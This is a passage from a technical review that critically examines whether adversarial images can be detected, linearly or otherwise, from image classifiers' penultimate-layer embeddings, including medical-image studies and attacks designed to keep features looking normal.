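Gorbett and Blanchard claim linear separability most directly. They used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, another trained on ImageNet, and a WideResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide. Their linear SVM receives the sorted softmax outputs along with the embedding. These outputs are a small part of the input for CIFAR-10 (10 of 2,058 numbers), but about a third for ImageNet (1,000 of 3,048) and more than half for Tiny ImageNet (200 of 328).

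The experiments included only successful attacks on images that the network had labelled correctly. FGSM had a budget of 0.01, and both Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks ran at κ = 0. PGD used the default settings of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, as did the CW attacks apart from κ. Most image sets contained 3,500 to 50,000 images. The table gives the AUC in percent under five-fold cross-validation, with a separate SVM for each row. "Confidence" is a baseline that uses only the largest softmax output.

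| Input to detect | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: SVM | Tiny ImageNet: confidence | Tiny ImageNet: SVM | ImageNet: confidence | ImageNet: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83.0 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 100 |
| CW, L2 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| CW, L∞ | 91.6 | 100 | 85.5 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 84.7 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Clean but mislabelled | 93.0 | 93.9 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
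| All faulty inputs pooled | 92.5 | 96.9 | 88.6 | 93.1 | 88.1 | 94.7 |

The better-known figures in the abstract are 97.3% for CIFAR-10, 95.7% for Tiny ImageNet and 94.1% for ImageNet. They pool adversarial images with mislabelled, corrupted and out-of-distribution ones (pictures of things outside the network's classes), so they do not measure attack detection. The first two also come from different networks, trained by other researchers with Outlier Exposure, which teaches a network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes when it sees unrelated pictures. The 94.1% for ImageNet is in a column headed as the area under the precision-recall curve, next to the 94.7% in the table above. If the AUC and precision-recall headings are swapped, the SVM's AUC on ImageNet becomes 93.0% for the L2 attack and 87.5% for the L∞ attack.

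Against the two CW attacks on ImageNet, the SVM does little better than confidence, and at a practical threshold it does worse. To catch 95% of the L∞ images, it flags 44.4% of the clean ones, while a threshold on confidence flags 32.0%. For the L2 attack, the rates are 23.6% and 22.3%. FGSM and PGD images are far easier for the SVM to detect. It catches 95% of them with false-positive rates of 0% and 0.1%, compared with 22.2% and 3.0% for confidence.

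The detector's performance also depends on how the classifier was trained. When Gorbett and Blanchard fitted their SVM to the Outlier Exposure networks, its AUC against the L∞ attack rose from 88.7% to 99.5% on Tiny ImageNet and fell from 100% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10. Neither change follows from the attack's definition, so the result in any one cell of the table may not reflect the attack alone.

### What the embedding contributes

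In an earlier version of the work, *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) fitted one linear SVM to the sorted softmax outputs and another to the embedding alone. The second SVM's results are the most relevant in either version because it is strictly linear in the embedding. The table again gives the AUC in percent.

| Input to detect | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: embedding | Tiny ImageNet: softmax | Tiny ImageNet: embedding | ImageNet: softmax | ImageNet: embedding |
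|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |
| CW, L2 | 96.4 | 100 | 98.2 | 57.0 | 96.6 | 77.2 |
| CW, L∞ | 78.0 | 100 | 92.0 | 60.0 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| Clean but mislabelled | 92.5 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 86.2 | 90.8 |

Each SVM in this comparison was fitted and tested on the same images, although cross-validation reportedly gave consistent results. This makes the high scores less reliable, but it strengthens the low scores as evidence against linear separability. On Tiny ImageNet, the SVM scored only 57.0% and 60.0% against the CW attacks, where guessing gives 50%, even though it had already seen every test image and its label. If a hyperplane had separated the two sets with a reasonable margin, the score would have been near 100%. For this network and these attacks, the embeddings are not linearly separable in any useful sense, and the joint detector's 96.7%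 against the L2 attack must come almost entirely from confidence.

A linear detector can separate PGD images from clean ones using only the embedding on all three networks, and can do the same for FGSM images on Tiny ImageNet (99.9%). Minimal attacks such as CW at κ = 0 stop at the class boundary, but PGD and FGSM do not. This difference is consistent with the SVM's failure to detect CW images on Tiny ImageNet.

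It is less clear why CW images are perfectly separable on CIFAR-10. Gorbett and Blanchard note the reversal but do not explain it. One possible explanation is that embedding dimensions with no effect on the label leave room for a shift common to all attacks. The CIFAR-10 network has at least 2,039 such dimensions out of 2,048. The ImageNet network, with 1,000 classes, has at least 1,049. The Tiny ImageNet network, with 200 classes and only 128 dimensions, may have none. The scores against the CW attacks fall in the same order. But three networks that also differ in architecture and image size are too few to test the idea, and a larger embedding also makes overfitting easier.

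Other results in the earlier version also show overfitting. The joint detector, with its 3,048 features, scored 100% against the L2 attack on ImageNet, 99.3% against the L∞ attack and 98.4% on mislabelled clean images. Under the later cross-validation, these scores fell to 91.1%, 84.7% and 86.8%. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, the embedding alone perfectly separated mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. A later test in the same work uses 9,903 correctly labelled digits. If these are all that the network got right out of the 10,000 test images, only 97 were mislabelled. Matching them with 97 correctly labelled images gives 194 points, and a random labelling of 194 points in general position has an even chance of being linearly separable in just 96 dimensions.

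In that later test, Gorbett and Blanchard used high-confidence CW attacks to make 270 adversarial digits. These had an average confidence of 99.9%, compared with 99.5% for correctly labelled digits, and the reported AUC was 99.5%. Against the full set of 9,903 clean digits, the AUC fell to 92.6%. The ratio of clean to adversarial images should not affect an AUC on average, so the drop suggests that the first figure was partly due to a small sample. The confidence baseline, which involves no training and cannot overfit, fell by less, from 83.2% to 80.2%.

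In a more convincing experiment, Gorbett and Blanchard held confidence nearly fixed by using only CIFAR-10 images that the network classified with more than 99.999% confidence. They used 342 faulty images of each type and no PGD images. Because the softmax outputs were practically constant, nearly all of the SVM's information had to come from the embedding. The SVM scored 92.2%, with an error of 2.6 points, while the confidence baseline scored 51.3%. A linear function of the embedding can therefore carry information about faulty images that confidence does not. However, the SVM's score averages over mislabelled, corrupted and out-of-distribution images as well as adversarial ones.

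Gorbett and Blanchard attribute their results to high dimensionality, citing theorems by Gorban and Tyukin under which random sets in moderately many dimensions are linearly separable with probability close to 1. This may partly explain why the training images were separable, but it can't explain why the detectors also worked on held-out images. Nor does it explain why they scored 100% against the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 but about 80% on ImageNet, when the embedding had 2,048 dimensions in both cases.

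### Attacks or mistakes

In the main experiments, the classifier mislabels only the adversarial images, so a detector that only recognised mistakes would score well. The rows for clean but mislabelled images in the two tables give a rough estimate of its score. Without any attack, the joint detector distinguishes mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones with an AUC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10, and 84.7% and 86.8% on the larger datasets. Its scores against the CW attacks on ImageNet, 91.1% and 84.7%, are close enough to these that mistake detection could account for most of its performance there. Its scores against FGSM and PGD are well above those for clean mislabelled images.

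Gorbett and Blanchard trained the SVM to tell FGSM images from clean images that the CIFAR-10 network mislabels, so the network had misclassified the images in both groups. Under cross-validation the SVM scored 100%, while confidence scored 63.4%. Taken at face value, this shows that the SVM detects more than mistakes, at least for FGSM.

This result calls for caution, because the SVM also scored 100% when separating the same mislabelled images from corrupted ones and from images in CIFAR-100, a dataset of other objects. It scored lower, 97.0%, when separating correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. One would expect the opposite, because a network typically has low confidence both on images it mislabels and on objects absent from its training data. There were only 475 mislabelled images, and something peculiar to them may have made all three comparisons easy. Repeating the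 experiment with CW or DeepFool images, and with a larger set of mislabelled natural images, would be more informative.

The experiment with corrupted but correctly labelled images as the clean side supports the same conclusion as the FGSM result. The AUC ranged from 95.6% to 100% depending on the faulty images, and was lowest when these were corrupted too. A detector that responded only to disturbed pixels would have done much worse, since both sides were disturbed. But the two sides still differed in whether their labels were correct. Neither of the two controls removes both the pixel difference and the label difference. That would require clean images misclassified because of non-adversarial noise, and an equal number of attacked images with the same spread of confidence.

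### Training on one attack and testing on another

Classifiers are unusually confident on PGD images and unusually unconfident on most other faulty images. The baseline in the first table can score 99.0% against PGD and 89.0% against the L2 attack on ImageNet only if it flags high confidence for PGD and low confidence for the L2 attack. If it flagged low confidence for both, it would score about 1% against PGD.

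The pooled SVM failed for the same reason. Gorbett and Blanchard found that it consistently missed PGD images and ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar objects chosen because networks are confident about them. They left both sets out of the pooled test and trained a second SVM on them, which scored 99.8%. They considered it impossible for one linear SVM to detect these two sets together with the other faulty inputs. That is true of a detector that depends on confidence, but a linear SVM could detect them all if every attack also shifted the embeddings in some other common direction. Their pooled SVM used 2,048 embedding values on ImageNet and did not find a usable shift of this kind.

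On CIFAR-10, they also trained an SVM on mislabelled, corrupted and out-of-distribution images and tested it on FGSM images, which were missing from its training data. The AUC was 82.2%, compared with 99.9% when the training data included FGSM images. So FGSM images share some linear signal with ordinary faults, but the near-perfect AUC depends on training with FGSM. The experiment includes only one attack and therefore can't show how well a linear detector transfers from one attack to another.

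Those figures come from a non-linear detector. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reduced the output of each of five successive blocks of a ResNet-34 to a vector and treated the five vectors as the words of a sentence. A small text-classification network then labelled the sentence clean or adversarial. They tested the detector on 11 attack settings, including AutoAttack, DeepFool and EAD, a variant of the CW attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

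How well the detectors transferred to other attacks depended strongly on the attack used to train them. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on DeepFool scored at least 96.1% against every other setting. One trained on FGSM with a budget of 0.1 scored 93.7% against DeepFool, 80.8% against EAD and 79.3% against PGD with a budget of 0.02. On CIFAR-100, the same FGSM training gave 64.9% against DeepFool and 59.2% against EAD. A detector trained on EAD scored below 50% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, meaning it tended to rank AutoAttack images as cleaner than clean ones. This detector used information from five layers and a curved boundary. A linear detector might transfer better or worse, but there is little reason to expect a single hyperplane to avoid the same failure.

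*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) fits a separate detector for each predicted ImageNet class. For each class, it samples many small random groups of units and keeps the groups whose average activation differs between clean and attacked images. At test time, it applies a likelihood-ratio test to a random selection of the groups kept for the predicted class, so the attacker cannot know in advance which units the test will use. The paper reports near-perfect detection with few false alarms.

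Each group average is a linear function of the activations. If one models the averages as normal variables with the same variances and correlations for clean and attacked images, the whole test is linear, with one hyperplane per class and selection. This is a weaker form of linear separability than a single boundary for all images. Two attacks that push embeddings in opposite directions end in different predicted classes, so their effects don't cancel as they would with a single boundary.

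### Adversarial images that lie among clean ones

Wang and colleagues report that DeepFool and EAD images are harder to distinguish from clean images than those of four other attacks. Part of their evidence is a t-SNE plot of the first residual block, an early layer, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in the penultimate layer. The rest is detection scores. On CIFAR-100, their detector, using all five blocks, had an AUC of 94.5% against DeepFool, 94.4% against EAD, and at least 99.5% against every other attack. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no gap, with AUCs of 99.4% against DeepFool and 99.5% against EAD.

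They also trained detectors on single blocks. In a standard ResNet-34, the averaged output of the last block is the penultimate-layer embedding. The detector trained on this vector alone scored 97.7% against DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and 88.9% on CIFAR-100. Against AutoAttack with a budget of 0.02, it scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on CIFAR-100. DeepFool was therefore easier to detect than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but harder on CIFAR-100. A detector trained on the raw pixels scored 99.96% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so the attack was easier to detect in the image than in the embedding.

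The same study includes a t-SNE plot of the last block for frog images that DeepFool caused the classifier to label as birds. The attacked frogs lie far from clean frogs and mix with clean birds. Yet the detector that uses only this block reaches 97.7% on the whole dataset, so the plot probably hides a difference that a trained boundary can find. The detector's boundary is nonlinear, and Wang and colleagues did not test a linear one.

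Looking only at the nearest clean images, however, works poorly. An older detector, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, checks whether an image's neighbours in a hidden layer belong to the class that the network predicts. Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline, following earlier work which reported that it performs best on the penultimate layer alone. On their ResNet-34, its AUC ranged from 68% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 79% on CIFAR-100. By this measure, many adversarial embeddings have much the same neighbours as clean embeddings of the class that the network wrongly predicts.

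*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) presents the clearest case against a general claim of separability. It studies the iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises objects by passing a camera image through a network trained on ImageNet. The robot passes 4,096 values from the penultimate layer to a separate classifier, which it can retrain with little computation when a person teaches it a new object. Melis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial image. A blind-spot image falls in a part of the embedding space that the classifier assigns to some class but that contains hardly any training images. A better classifier can reject it without any change to the network. An indistinguishable image falls among the training images of another class, so no linear or nonlinear boundary in that space can separate it from them.

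*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports results on 28 household objects for a defence against blind-spot images. The defence used an SVM with a Gaussian kernel for each class. The score of such an SVM falls as an image moves away from the training data, so the defence rejected any image for which no class had a positive score. The attack maximised the score of a target class within an L2 limit on the perturbation. According to the paper, rejection helped only against small perturbations and caused some additional errors on unaltered images. With larger perturbations, the embeddings became indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like the target object.

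Even the larger changes were small. By their account, changes became barely visible only above an L2 distance of 150 to 200, with colour values running from 0 to 255. For the robot's images of 128 by 128 pixels, a distance of 200 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.9 in each colour value. An attack can therefore move an embedding from one class into the middle of another with changes that few people would notice.

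### Objective, confidence and budget

PGD with a large budget also produces confident mistakes, yet Gorbett and Blanchard's linear SVM separates its images from clean ones almost perfectly. The two results are compatible because the attacks maximise different functions. A logit is linear in the embedding and has no upper limit, so an attack that keeps raising it moves the embedding outward, past the clean images of the target class. The score of a Gaussian-kernel SVM is high only near stored examples of the target class, so an attack that raises this score moves the embedding towards the clean images, much as a feature-matching attack does.

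The attack is also adaptive in effect, because it raises the score used to decide whether to reject an image. Melis and colleagues did not train a detector on the resulting images, so their experiment doesn't measure the AUC of the best possible hyperplane. But if the embeddings are indistinguishable, that AUC is close to 50%.

The attack's objective also determines whether a larger budget helps the attacker or the defender. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a detector trained on FGSM scored 79.3% against PGD with a budget of 0.02 and 98.4% with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). A baseline that measures the distance to the clean images of each class, adjusted for their spread, rose from 88.5% to 97.8%. PGD uses the larger budget to move its images farther from the clean ones, which makes them easier to detect, whereas the attacker on the iCub uses it to get closer to the target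 class, and the defence stops working.

An attacker could also match the confidences of CW images to those of clean pictures by choosing an intermediate κ for each image. The softmax half of the detector would then have little information to tell them apart. Gorbett and Blanchard's CW images had low confidence because κ was 0, and PGD images have high confidence, so both stand out from clean ImageNet pictures. Gorbett and Blanchard tried higher values of κ only on handwritten digits, where they aimed for the highest confidence rather than a typical one. On photographs, the only evidence of how well the embedding would still separate adversarial from clean images is their comparison at κ = 0, in which the embedding's AUC ranged from 57% to 100% depending on the network.

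## Medical images: near-perfect detection, then an attack that hides from it

Detectors have had both their best results and one of their worst failures on medical images. Ma and colleagues reported AUCs above 98% for a detector that used only the penultimate-layer embedding, on three kinds of medical image and against four attacks. Yao and colleagues modified such attacks to keep the embeddings of adversarial images close to those of clean images. Against the modified attacks, most of the detectors they tried did worse than random guessing on chest X-rays.

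### Four detectors on three diagnostic tasks

Ma and colleagues trained networks to find diabetic eye disease in fundus images, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They started each network from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its top layer with a dense layer of 128 units followed by a two-class output layer. The activations of the 128 units are the penultimate-layer embedding.

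They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM, PGD and the PGD-style version of CW. At a budget of 1/255, the three iterative attacks reduced accuracy from around 90% to below 0.5%, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet often need a budget above 8/255. They then trained detectors on one part of the attacked test images and scored the detectors on the rest. The held-out part had 2,129 fundus images, 1,677 X-rays and only 107 skin images, and they attacked only those that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the range of AUCs over the four attacks, in percent.

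| Detector | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, penultimate layer | 100 | 99.3–100 | 100 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, all layers | 94.2–99.6 | 78.4–96.9 | 64.8–95.9 |
| Random forest on the embedding | 99.97–100 | 99.97–100 | 98.7–99.8 |
| SVM on the quantized embedding | 98.9–99.95 | 87.6–99.2 | 86.5–95.5 |

Kernel density, introduced by Feinman and colleagues, is low when few clean training images of the predicted class lie nearby. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the data spread out in around that image. Wherever a detector's scores differed between attacks, FGSM images were the hardest to detect, even though FGSM was the weakest attack on the classifier.

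Ma and colleagues also tested whether detectors transfer between attacks. Detectors trained on FGSM or PGD images scored 100% against each of the other three attacks, on all three datasets, whereas transfer on natural images depended heavily on the training attack. But the medical training and test sets contained the same pictures. For example, a detector trained on all the available clean images and their FGSM copies was then tested on those same clean images and their PGD copies. A flexible detector can pass this test by memorizing the clean images and labeling everything else adversarial.

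The scores suggest that this happened. On new skin images attacked with FGSM, a random forest trained on FGSM scored 98.65%, and the SVM on the quantized embedding scored 86.53%. It would be odd for either detector to do better on an attack missing from its training data than on the one it was trained on, unless training on the same pictures helped. According to the text, the transfer test used the quantized embedding, but according to the table caption it used the ordinary one. A proper test would use both new images and a new attack.

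### How much of this is linear

Ma and colleagues base their phrase "almost linearly separable", with its proviso about non-linear transformations, on t-SNE plots. Neither those plots nor the random forest and kernel density detectors test for a flat boundary. The held-out scores show that the embedding contains enough information to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, at least for these networks and attacks. Ma and colleagues report no linear SVM or logistic regression on the 128 values, so it is unknown whether a hyperplane could separate the two groups.

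One reason to doubt linear separability is that untargeted attacks on two classes push embeddings in opposite directions, so a hyperplane can flag both groups only if the attacks also share some other shift. Kernel density doesn't need a shared shift, because it flags any embedding that lies where clean images are rare. We would therefore expect its scores of nearly 100% whether or not a linear detector could separate the embeddings.

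Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) state the claim more strongly in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. They cite the t-SNE plots as showing that the deep features are almost linearly separable, but omit the remark about non-linear transformations. They then use the claim to explain why attacks on medical images are easier to detect than other attacks.

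### Why medical attacks might stand out

Ma and colleagues' explanation starts with the simplicity of the networks' internal representations. When they averaged a late layer's activations over its channels, a natural image activated a large part of the resulting map and a medical image only a small part. A slight distortion is therefore conspicuous in the medical image's map but hard to notice in the natural image's. They also mapped which parts of each picture most influenced the output. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the network's attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved attention from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

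The evidence for this explanation is a handful of example images. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the images with the simplest representations were the easiest to detect. They suspect that a smaller network would suit these tasks better, but did not test whether it would make detection harder. The explanation also concerns how attacks look in maps of the image, but the network averages away most of the spatial detail in those maps to produce the embedding.

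The contrast they draw with natural images is also weaker than it looks, because much of the gap depends on the choice of detector. They cite earlier work in which kernel density and LID often scored below 80% on natural images against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. In the extended version by Yao and colleagues, which ran several detectors on both kinds of image, kernel density scored only 76.4% on CIFAR-10 under BIM with a budget of 8/256, compared with 100% on chest X-rays at 1/256. But an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, working on the penultimate-layer embedding, scored 96.9% on CIFAR-10, and 99.0% at double the budget. Gorbett and Blanchard's linear SVM did about as well against PGD on ImageNet.

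### Less tidy results from other medical data

Other medical studies find less complete separation even when the attacker does not try to evade detection. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, used cross-sectional retinal scans in four classes. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the penultimate-layer embeddings of clean training images and rejected any image that had a low probability under this model. They trained the detector without adversarial images, so it could not overfit to one attack.

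Against PGD with a budget of 0.005, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.852 for an ordinary network. In a t-SNE plot by Li and colleagues, many attacked images lie far from the clean ones, but some lie very close, and they treat these as images the detector cannot catch. To address this, they train the classifier to label attacked images correctly. With this training, the average area rose to 0.973.

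The two figures are hard to compare because guessing would achieve an area equal to the share of positive cases in the test set, and Li and colleagues do not specify whether attacked or clean images count as positive. PGD fooled the ordinary network on 885 of 1,000 images and the retrained one on only 136. If attacked images count as positive, guessing would give 0.47 for the first network and 0.12 for the second, so the improvement is large. If clean images count as positive, guessing would give 0.53 and 0.88, and the second detector looks much less impressive.

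Joel and colleagues tested five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Three of them were a logistic regression, an SVM and a random forest applied to features from a separate network, so the experiment cannot show how the attacked classifier's own embedding responds to an attack. The random forest was the weakest of the five. Against PGD with a budget of 0.004, or about 1/255, its accuracy was 90.6% on CT, 86.9% on MRI and 67.1% on mammograms, where guessing would give 50%. A ResNet trained directly on the pixels reached 100% on CT and mammograms and 90.0% on MRI. All the detectors did worse as the budget shrank.

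Apparently by accident, the experiment also makes it possible to test whether the detector is only recognising the classifier's mistakes, which most other experiments do not. The classifier's accuracy was 75.4% on clean CT images and 25.6% on attacked ones. These add up to about 100%, as do the figures for mammograms and MRI, which suggests that the attack reversed nearly every label, whether right or wrong. If so, about a quarter of the attacked CT images had correct labels and about a quarter of the clean ones had wrong labels. A detector that recognised every mistake and nothing else would then have an accuracy of about 75% on CT and 76% on mammograms, so the ResNet's 100% on both cannot come from recognising mistakes alone. Its 90.0% on MRI could, because the classifier was right on 92.4% of clean MRI images and such a detector would therefore reach about 92%.

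### An attack that keeps its features ordinary

Ma and colleagues expected that future attacks might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones. Yao and colleagues built such an attack, called a hierarchical feature constraint. The attacker first models where the features of clean images from the target class lie at each layer of the network, again with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The attacker then alters the image to get the wrong label at the output while moving its features at every layer close to the centre of a group of clean ones. Older feature-matching attacks imitate one particular image. Yao and colleagues argue that this is hard to do with small changes to the image, because medical images differ in their backgrounds and lesions, and that it is easier to move the features towards the nearest group of clean ones.

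The attacker in the main test knows the classifier's weights but nothing about the detector. Yao and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, another standard network, with 3,663 fundus images and 5,863 chest X-rays. The images came from different collections than those Ma and colleagues used. Yao and colleagues removed every test image that the classifier mislabelled without an attack, so their results don't show whether the detectors respond to the attack or to the classifier's mistake. Their stated split left about 220 fundus images and 320 X-rays for scoring the detectors.

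None of the detectors is linear in the embedding. The SVM, which has a Gaussian kernel, and kernel density use only the penultimate layer. The set of small neural networks, LID, and Mahalanobis distance each combine information from many layers. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average clean image, scaled by how much clean images vary in each direction. The table gives AUCs in percent for BIM on the ResNet-50 with a budget of 1/256, with and without the hiding term.

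| Detector | Fundus: plain | Fundus: hidden | Chest X-ray: plain | Chest X-ray: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0 | 74.2 | 100 | 73.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 | 6.4 | 100 | 0.0 |
| LID | 99.8 | 78.3 | 100 | 48.6 |
| SVM | 99.5 | 28.6 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Neural networks | 100 | 60.0 | 100 | 31.8 |

The hidden attack still produced the attacker's intended label on 99.5% of fundus images and 90.9% of X-rays. A sixth detector, which measures how much the output varies when units are randomly turned off, also performed poorly against plain BIM. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean images, the best remaining detector on fundus images was LID, which caught 40.6% of the attacks. On X-rays, none of the remaining detectors caught more than 6.9%.

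On X-rays, kernel density had an AUC of 73.1%, which means it usually scored a hidden image as more suspicious than a clean one. But it caught only 6.8% of hidden images at the threshold that flags 10% of clean ones. This can happen if the scores of hidden images are clustered above those of most clean images but below those of the most unusual clean ones. If so, a detector that flagged scores in that cluster would catch more hidden images than one that flags only the highest scores.

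For the plain CW attack, Yao and colleagues set κ to the average lead of the top logit in each dataset, so the attacked images should lie about as far inside the wrong class as an average clean image lies inside its own. The SVM still detected them with an AUC of 99.8% on fundus images and 100% on X-rays. The theorem that gradients always point straight across the classifier's decision boundary therefore seems insufficient to explain the detection. The SVM must be using differences that lie mostly in other directions, and any shift common to attacks on both classes would also have to lie in those directions.

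### What an AUC near zero means

Yao and colleagues treat lower AUCs as better for the attacker. This is right for a fixed detector, because a hidden image with a very low score passes any sensible threshold. But a lower AUC doesn't always mean the images are better hidden. An AUC of 0.0 for Mahalanobis distance on X-rays means that, to within rounding, every attacked image looked more typical than every clean one. The extended version of the paper confirms that the hiding term pushed features closer to the clean average than those of clean images are.

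We can infer from this that the old detector's score would still separate the two sets of images perfectly if its sign were reversed, even though the detector failed completely. Yao and colleagues do not discuss this. Reversing the score would likewise raise any AUC below 50%. On fundus images, the SVM's AUC would rise from 28.6% to 71.4% and the Mahalanobis detector's from 6.4% to 93.6%. So although the Mahalanobis detector failed worst on fundus images, its score retained more information about which of them were attacked than the scores from kernel density and LID, which seemed to perform better.

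High-dimensional geometry makes such overshooting likely. If clean embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution in 2,048 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean would average 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. Almost none would be close to the mean, even though the density is highest there. An attacked embedding just 10% closer than usual would have a squared distance of about 1,660, six standard deviations below average. An attack that minimizes this distance will therefore produce images whose embeddings are closer to the mean than those of clean images. Real features are not Gaussian, but the result on X-rays was the same when the attacker used anywhere from 1 to 128 Gaussian components.

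Separability by Mahalanobis distance differs from linear separability in the penultimate layer because the score uses all the layers, and within each layer a surface of constant distance is an ellipsoid around the mean. If clean embeddings surround the hidden adversarial ones, like the shell around the ball in the earlier example, Mahalanobis distance could have an AUC of 0.0 while the best linear detector, even after retraining, did little better than guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

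A defender might flag images whose distance is too large, which would catch the plain attack, or too small, which would catch the hidden one. The attacker could then aim for an average distance rather than the smallest one. Neither version of the work tests this defense or the attacker's response to it.

### Comparison with other attacks that target detectors

Yao and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones under the same budget. Two of these imitate the features of a clean image, either a random one or the most similar one. The other two add the score of one detector, kernel density or LID, to their objective. The table shows AUCs on fundus images, in percent.

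| What the attack imitates or lowers | Kernel density | Mahalanobis | LID | SVM | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random clean image | 75.1 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 48.2 | 93.7 |
| The kernel density score | 51.6 | 86.5 | 90.9 | 45.3 | 95.0 |
| The LID score | 87.6 | 85.4 | 93.4 | 61.2 | 96.2 |
| Clean features at every layer | 74.2 | 6.4 | 78.3 | 28.6 | 60.0 |

If a defender can reverse a score, the attacker's ideal AUC is 50%. By that standard, the new attack is much harder to detect with the neural networks and somewhat harder with LID, but easier to detect than all three older attacks with the SVM or Mahalanobis distance. Targeting the kernel density score reduced that detector to near guessing but had little effect on the neural networks. An attack on one detector can evidently leave the features abnormal in ways that another can detect.

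The table omits the attack that imitates the most similar clean image, because the AUCs that Yao and colleagues report for it on fundus images are identical to those for the random-image attack on X-rays. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error. For one attack on X-rays, the extended version also gives the SVM an AUC of 8.9% and a detection rate of 46.7% at a 10% false-positive rate, which is impossible because that detection rate implies an AUC of at least 42%. These errors do not undermine the main result, which holds across attacks and datasets, but individual values deserve some caution.

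### Without the weights

Yao and colleagues also tested a case that is harder for the attacker, who knows the type of network but not its weights. The attacker trains a substitute on the same images and attacks it, hoping that the results also fool the real classifier and its detectors. With a budget of 4/256 on fundus images and the ResNet-50, the hidden attack succeeded on 68.2% of images, compared with 83.2% for plain BIM. Most of the detectors failed here too. The AUC was 78.0% for kernel density, 68.0% for LID, 43.8% for the neural networks, 16.9% for the SVM and 9.1% for Mahalanobis distance.

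On X-rays, by contrast, the hidden attack succeeded on 76.4% of images, but Mahalanobis distance still had an AUC of 85.9% and kernel density 89.4%. Controlling the features precisely on X-rays seems to require the actual weights, at least for this network, but on the VGG-16 the Mahalanobis AUC for X-rays fell to 8.6%.

The results for plain BIM, which is not designed to evade detection, are more surprising. On X-rays, the ResNet-50's SVM had an AUC of 24.1% against BIM images made on a substitute network, although the same type of detector had scored 100% against BIM images made with the real weights. For the VGG-16, kernel density scored 46.4% on X-rays and 72.3% on fundus images. If the detectors were trained on attacks made with the real weights, as in the main test, then near-perfect detection does not transfer even to the same attack computed on another copy of the network. An attack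 on a substitute follows the substitute's gradients, so it need not displace the real network's embedding in the direction that the detector learned.

### Brain scans and small photographs

The extended version adds 1,486 CT scans of brain haemorrhages with four causes, which the classifier processes as three-dimensional volumes. Every detector scored 100% against four attacks without the hiding term. When the term was added, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.0% for all four attacks. Kernel density and LID had AUCs between 49% and 62%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The SVM did better than on the other datasets, with AUCs between 66.5% and 77.9%, so some difference in the penultimate layer survived the attack.

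On CIFAR-10, hiding was much less effective. With a budget of 16/256, the hiding term lowered AUC from 99.0% to 85.8% for the SVM, from 99.0% to 76.4% for Mahalanobis distance, and from 100% to 80.7% for the neural networks. Kernel density was an exception, with its AUC falling from 87.5% to 24.0%. This budget and the 1/256 used for X-rays were each about twice the smallest one that reliably fooled the classifier. Yao and colleagues attribute hiding's greater success on medical images to how easily an attack can move their features, which they had measured in their stress test. A plain attack moves these features far outside the clean range, and a hidden attack can easily move them back.

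Yao and colleagues also used the hiding term to detect unusual images. They pasted artificial lesions into clean scans, and the score at the last layer detected the altered scans with AUCs between 84.9% and 99.7%. This is encouraging for finding anomalies, but it suggests a practical difficulty for catching attacks, because a detector that flags atypical features may also flag scans from patients with rare conditions, which hospitals would especially want to avoid rejecting.

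### Training a detector against hidden images

In both versions of the work, the detectors were trained only on plain attacks, and Yao and colleagues never retrained one on hidden images. Their results show that existing detectors fail on these images. Whether a new boundary could separate them from clean images remains open.

Yao, He and Zhou (2021) provide the nearest evidence in *Medical Aegis*. They first repeated the hidden attack on fundus images and again got very low AUCs for Mahalanobis distance, from 0.7% to 5.2%. They then trained a neural detector for each class against an attacker that kept trying to fool it. The detector combines features from early, middle and late parts of the network because they reasoned that an attack can change early features much less than late ones, and so leaves traces in the early ones. For the ResNet-50, the detector's AUC against the hidden attack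 was about 97% or higher on both fundus images and X-rays. When the attacker knew the detector's parameters and attacked it directly, the AUC was still between 90% and 93%.

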